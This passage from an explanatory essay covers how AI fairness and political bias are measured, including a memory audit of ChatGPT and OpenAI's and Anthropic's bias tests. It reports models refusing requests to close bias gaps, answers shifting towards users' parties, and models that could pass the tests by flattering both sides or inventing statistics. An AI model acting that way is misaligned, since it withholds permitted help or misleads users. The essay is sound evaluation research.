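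Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum acceptable rates that a system must reach for every group. With a minimum of 80%, only the program with better data on group B would pass. A minimum rate is a single-value test applied to each group separately, so unlike a comparison, it can miss gaps between groups. Rates of 99% and 80% would also pass, despite a gap almost as large as the original one.

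Governments have also levelled down. In the 1960s, a court ruled against segregation in the public facilities of Jackson, Mississippi, and the city closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and White residents swim together. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the closure did not deny Black residents equal protection of the law, since nobody could use the pools.

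Some philosophers think equality has value even in cases like these. Larry Temkin holds that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world in which only some people are, because it is more equal. He thinks equality is only one of the things that matter, so he doesn't conclude that anyone should blind the sighted. On this view, a system with a gap of zero is better in one respect than a system with a larger gap, but it may still be worse overall.

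Treating one group worse isn't always levelling down, because it can benefit the other group. If men and women compete for 100 jobs, a company that hires fewer men can hire more women. But a model that insults group A more often doesn't insult group B less as a result. Model 3, with rates of 1% for group A and 5% for group B, could reach a perfect difference score by raising its rate for group A to 5%.

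Refusals are a less obvious case. If a chatbot writes jokes about men but refuses to write them about women, its developer can close the gap by making it refuse both. Someone has to read the jokes about men to find out whether they were demeaning, which would make the change an improvement, or harmless fun, which would make it levelling down.

### Text that passes every check on its own

A single score is least useful when there is no correct level for a text to reach. In Wan and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote reference letters for Kelly and Joseph, and both letters would probably pass a check for sentiment, toxicity or regard. Counting the words about leadership in Kelly's letter wouldn't help, because there is no right number. Researchers can find a tendency to praise men for leadership and women for warmth only by comparing many letters about men with many about women.

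The prompt for Kelly's letter contained only a name, an age, a gender and a university, so there was no record to check the letter against. If Kelly were a real student who had captained the debating team, a letter that left that out would be unfair to her, regardless of what ChatGPT had written about Joseph.

The contrast can be as small as a verb, as in Lin and Li's pair "She daydreams about being a doctor" and "He pursues his dream of being a doctor". Neither sentence is insulting, but only the man acts on his ambition.

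A newer test found a similarly subtle pattern in political answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of 160 American users in the last days before the November midterm elections. Each user asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate, so checking each answer for endorsements would have found almost nothing.

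The researchers also had two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rate each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans), without telling them which answers used memory. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers subtracted the ordinary variation:

effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers in the same setting

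Suppose one user's answers are rated −3 and −2 with memory, and −1 and 0 without it. The four gaps between an answer with memory and an answer without it are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The two answers within each setting differ by 1, so the effect of memory is 2 − 1 = 1.

In the audit, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. In a separate calculation, memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The analysis is preliminary, and the shifts are small enough that few readers would notice one in a single answer.

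Reading a single answer can be misleading. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked ChatGPT whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer was rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. ChatGPT may have adjusted its answer to the person asking, but a reader who saw only the 0 could conclude that it treats everyone the same. For one user, the change could also be due to chance, so the researchers needed several answers from each of many people.

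### Two tests for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political bias in late 2025. OpenAI scores replies one at a time, and Anthropic judges them in pairs.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded every reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

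Even the reference replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. A model's score on this single-value metric therefore means little without the score for those replies as a comparison.

OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, and acknowledged that the figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If 1% of replies were political, for example, up to 1% of those could show bias under this estimate.

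The score also doesn't show which way a model leans. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. If a grader gave every such answer 0.5 for expressing an opinion, both models would average 0.5, and so would a model that chose each party half the time. OpenAI objected that Convovo used a developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The midterm audit supports that objection, since it found few endorsements. The audit's and Convovo's results can both be right, because Convovo forbade the models to hedge.

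OpenAI's test includes one comparison that can show the direction of a bias. The researchers averaged the scores separately for prompts of each political slant and found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. But the liberal and conservative prompts ask different questions, which might explain the gap. On immigration, for example, the milder liberal prompt asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, while the milder conservative prompt asks about the biggest costs of an open border.

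Anthropic's test uses more closely matched prompts. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs. In each pair, the two prompts make a request on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side's position and a few bullet points for the other's would score low for even-handedness. Both replies could pass OpenAI's test, which doesn't penalise one-sided coverage when the user has asked for it.

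Anthropic also measured two features of single replies: whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether they refused the request.

| Model | Even-handedness, judged on pairs | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did, but it treated the two sides much less equally. It also refused more often, but not by enough to explain a gap of nearly 30 points in even-handedness, so most of the unequal treatment must have been in the replies it wrote. The exact ranking is less certain because Anthropic ran only some models with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and it found that these prompts can noticeably change even-handedness.

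Pairs of replies can also match because both are bad. A model that told both liberals and conservatives they were right about everything could answer them with equal depth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's grader would check each reply for that fault, as amplifying the user's stance. Similarly, if ChatGPT's memory moved its answers equally far towards each user's own party, it would treat the two sides equally but still give each user slanted information. Anthropic's test wouldn't detect any effect of memory, because it uses single short prompts with no earlier conversation. Neither company's criteria list false statements as a separate fault, so a model that invented equally convincing statistics for both parties might do well on both tests.

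A model that refuses both prompts in a pair treats the two sides equally, but Anthropic's definition of even-handedness rules this out by requiring helpful replies to both. The definition therefore contains an absolute standard, which graders don't always apply in the same way. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

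Anthropic still uses the paired prompts. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, the model scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, that model is slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. With scores this close to the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes the best models very well. The percentage also doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model could score 98% even if all its lapses favoured the same party.
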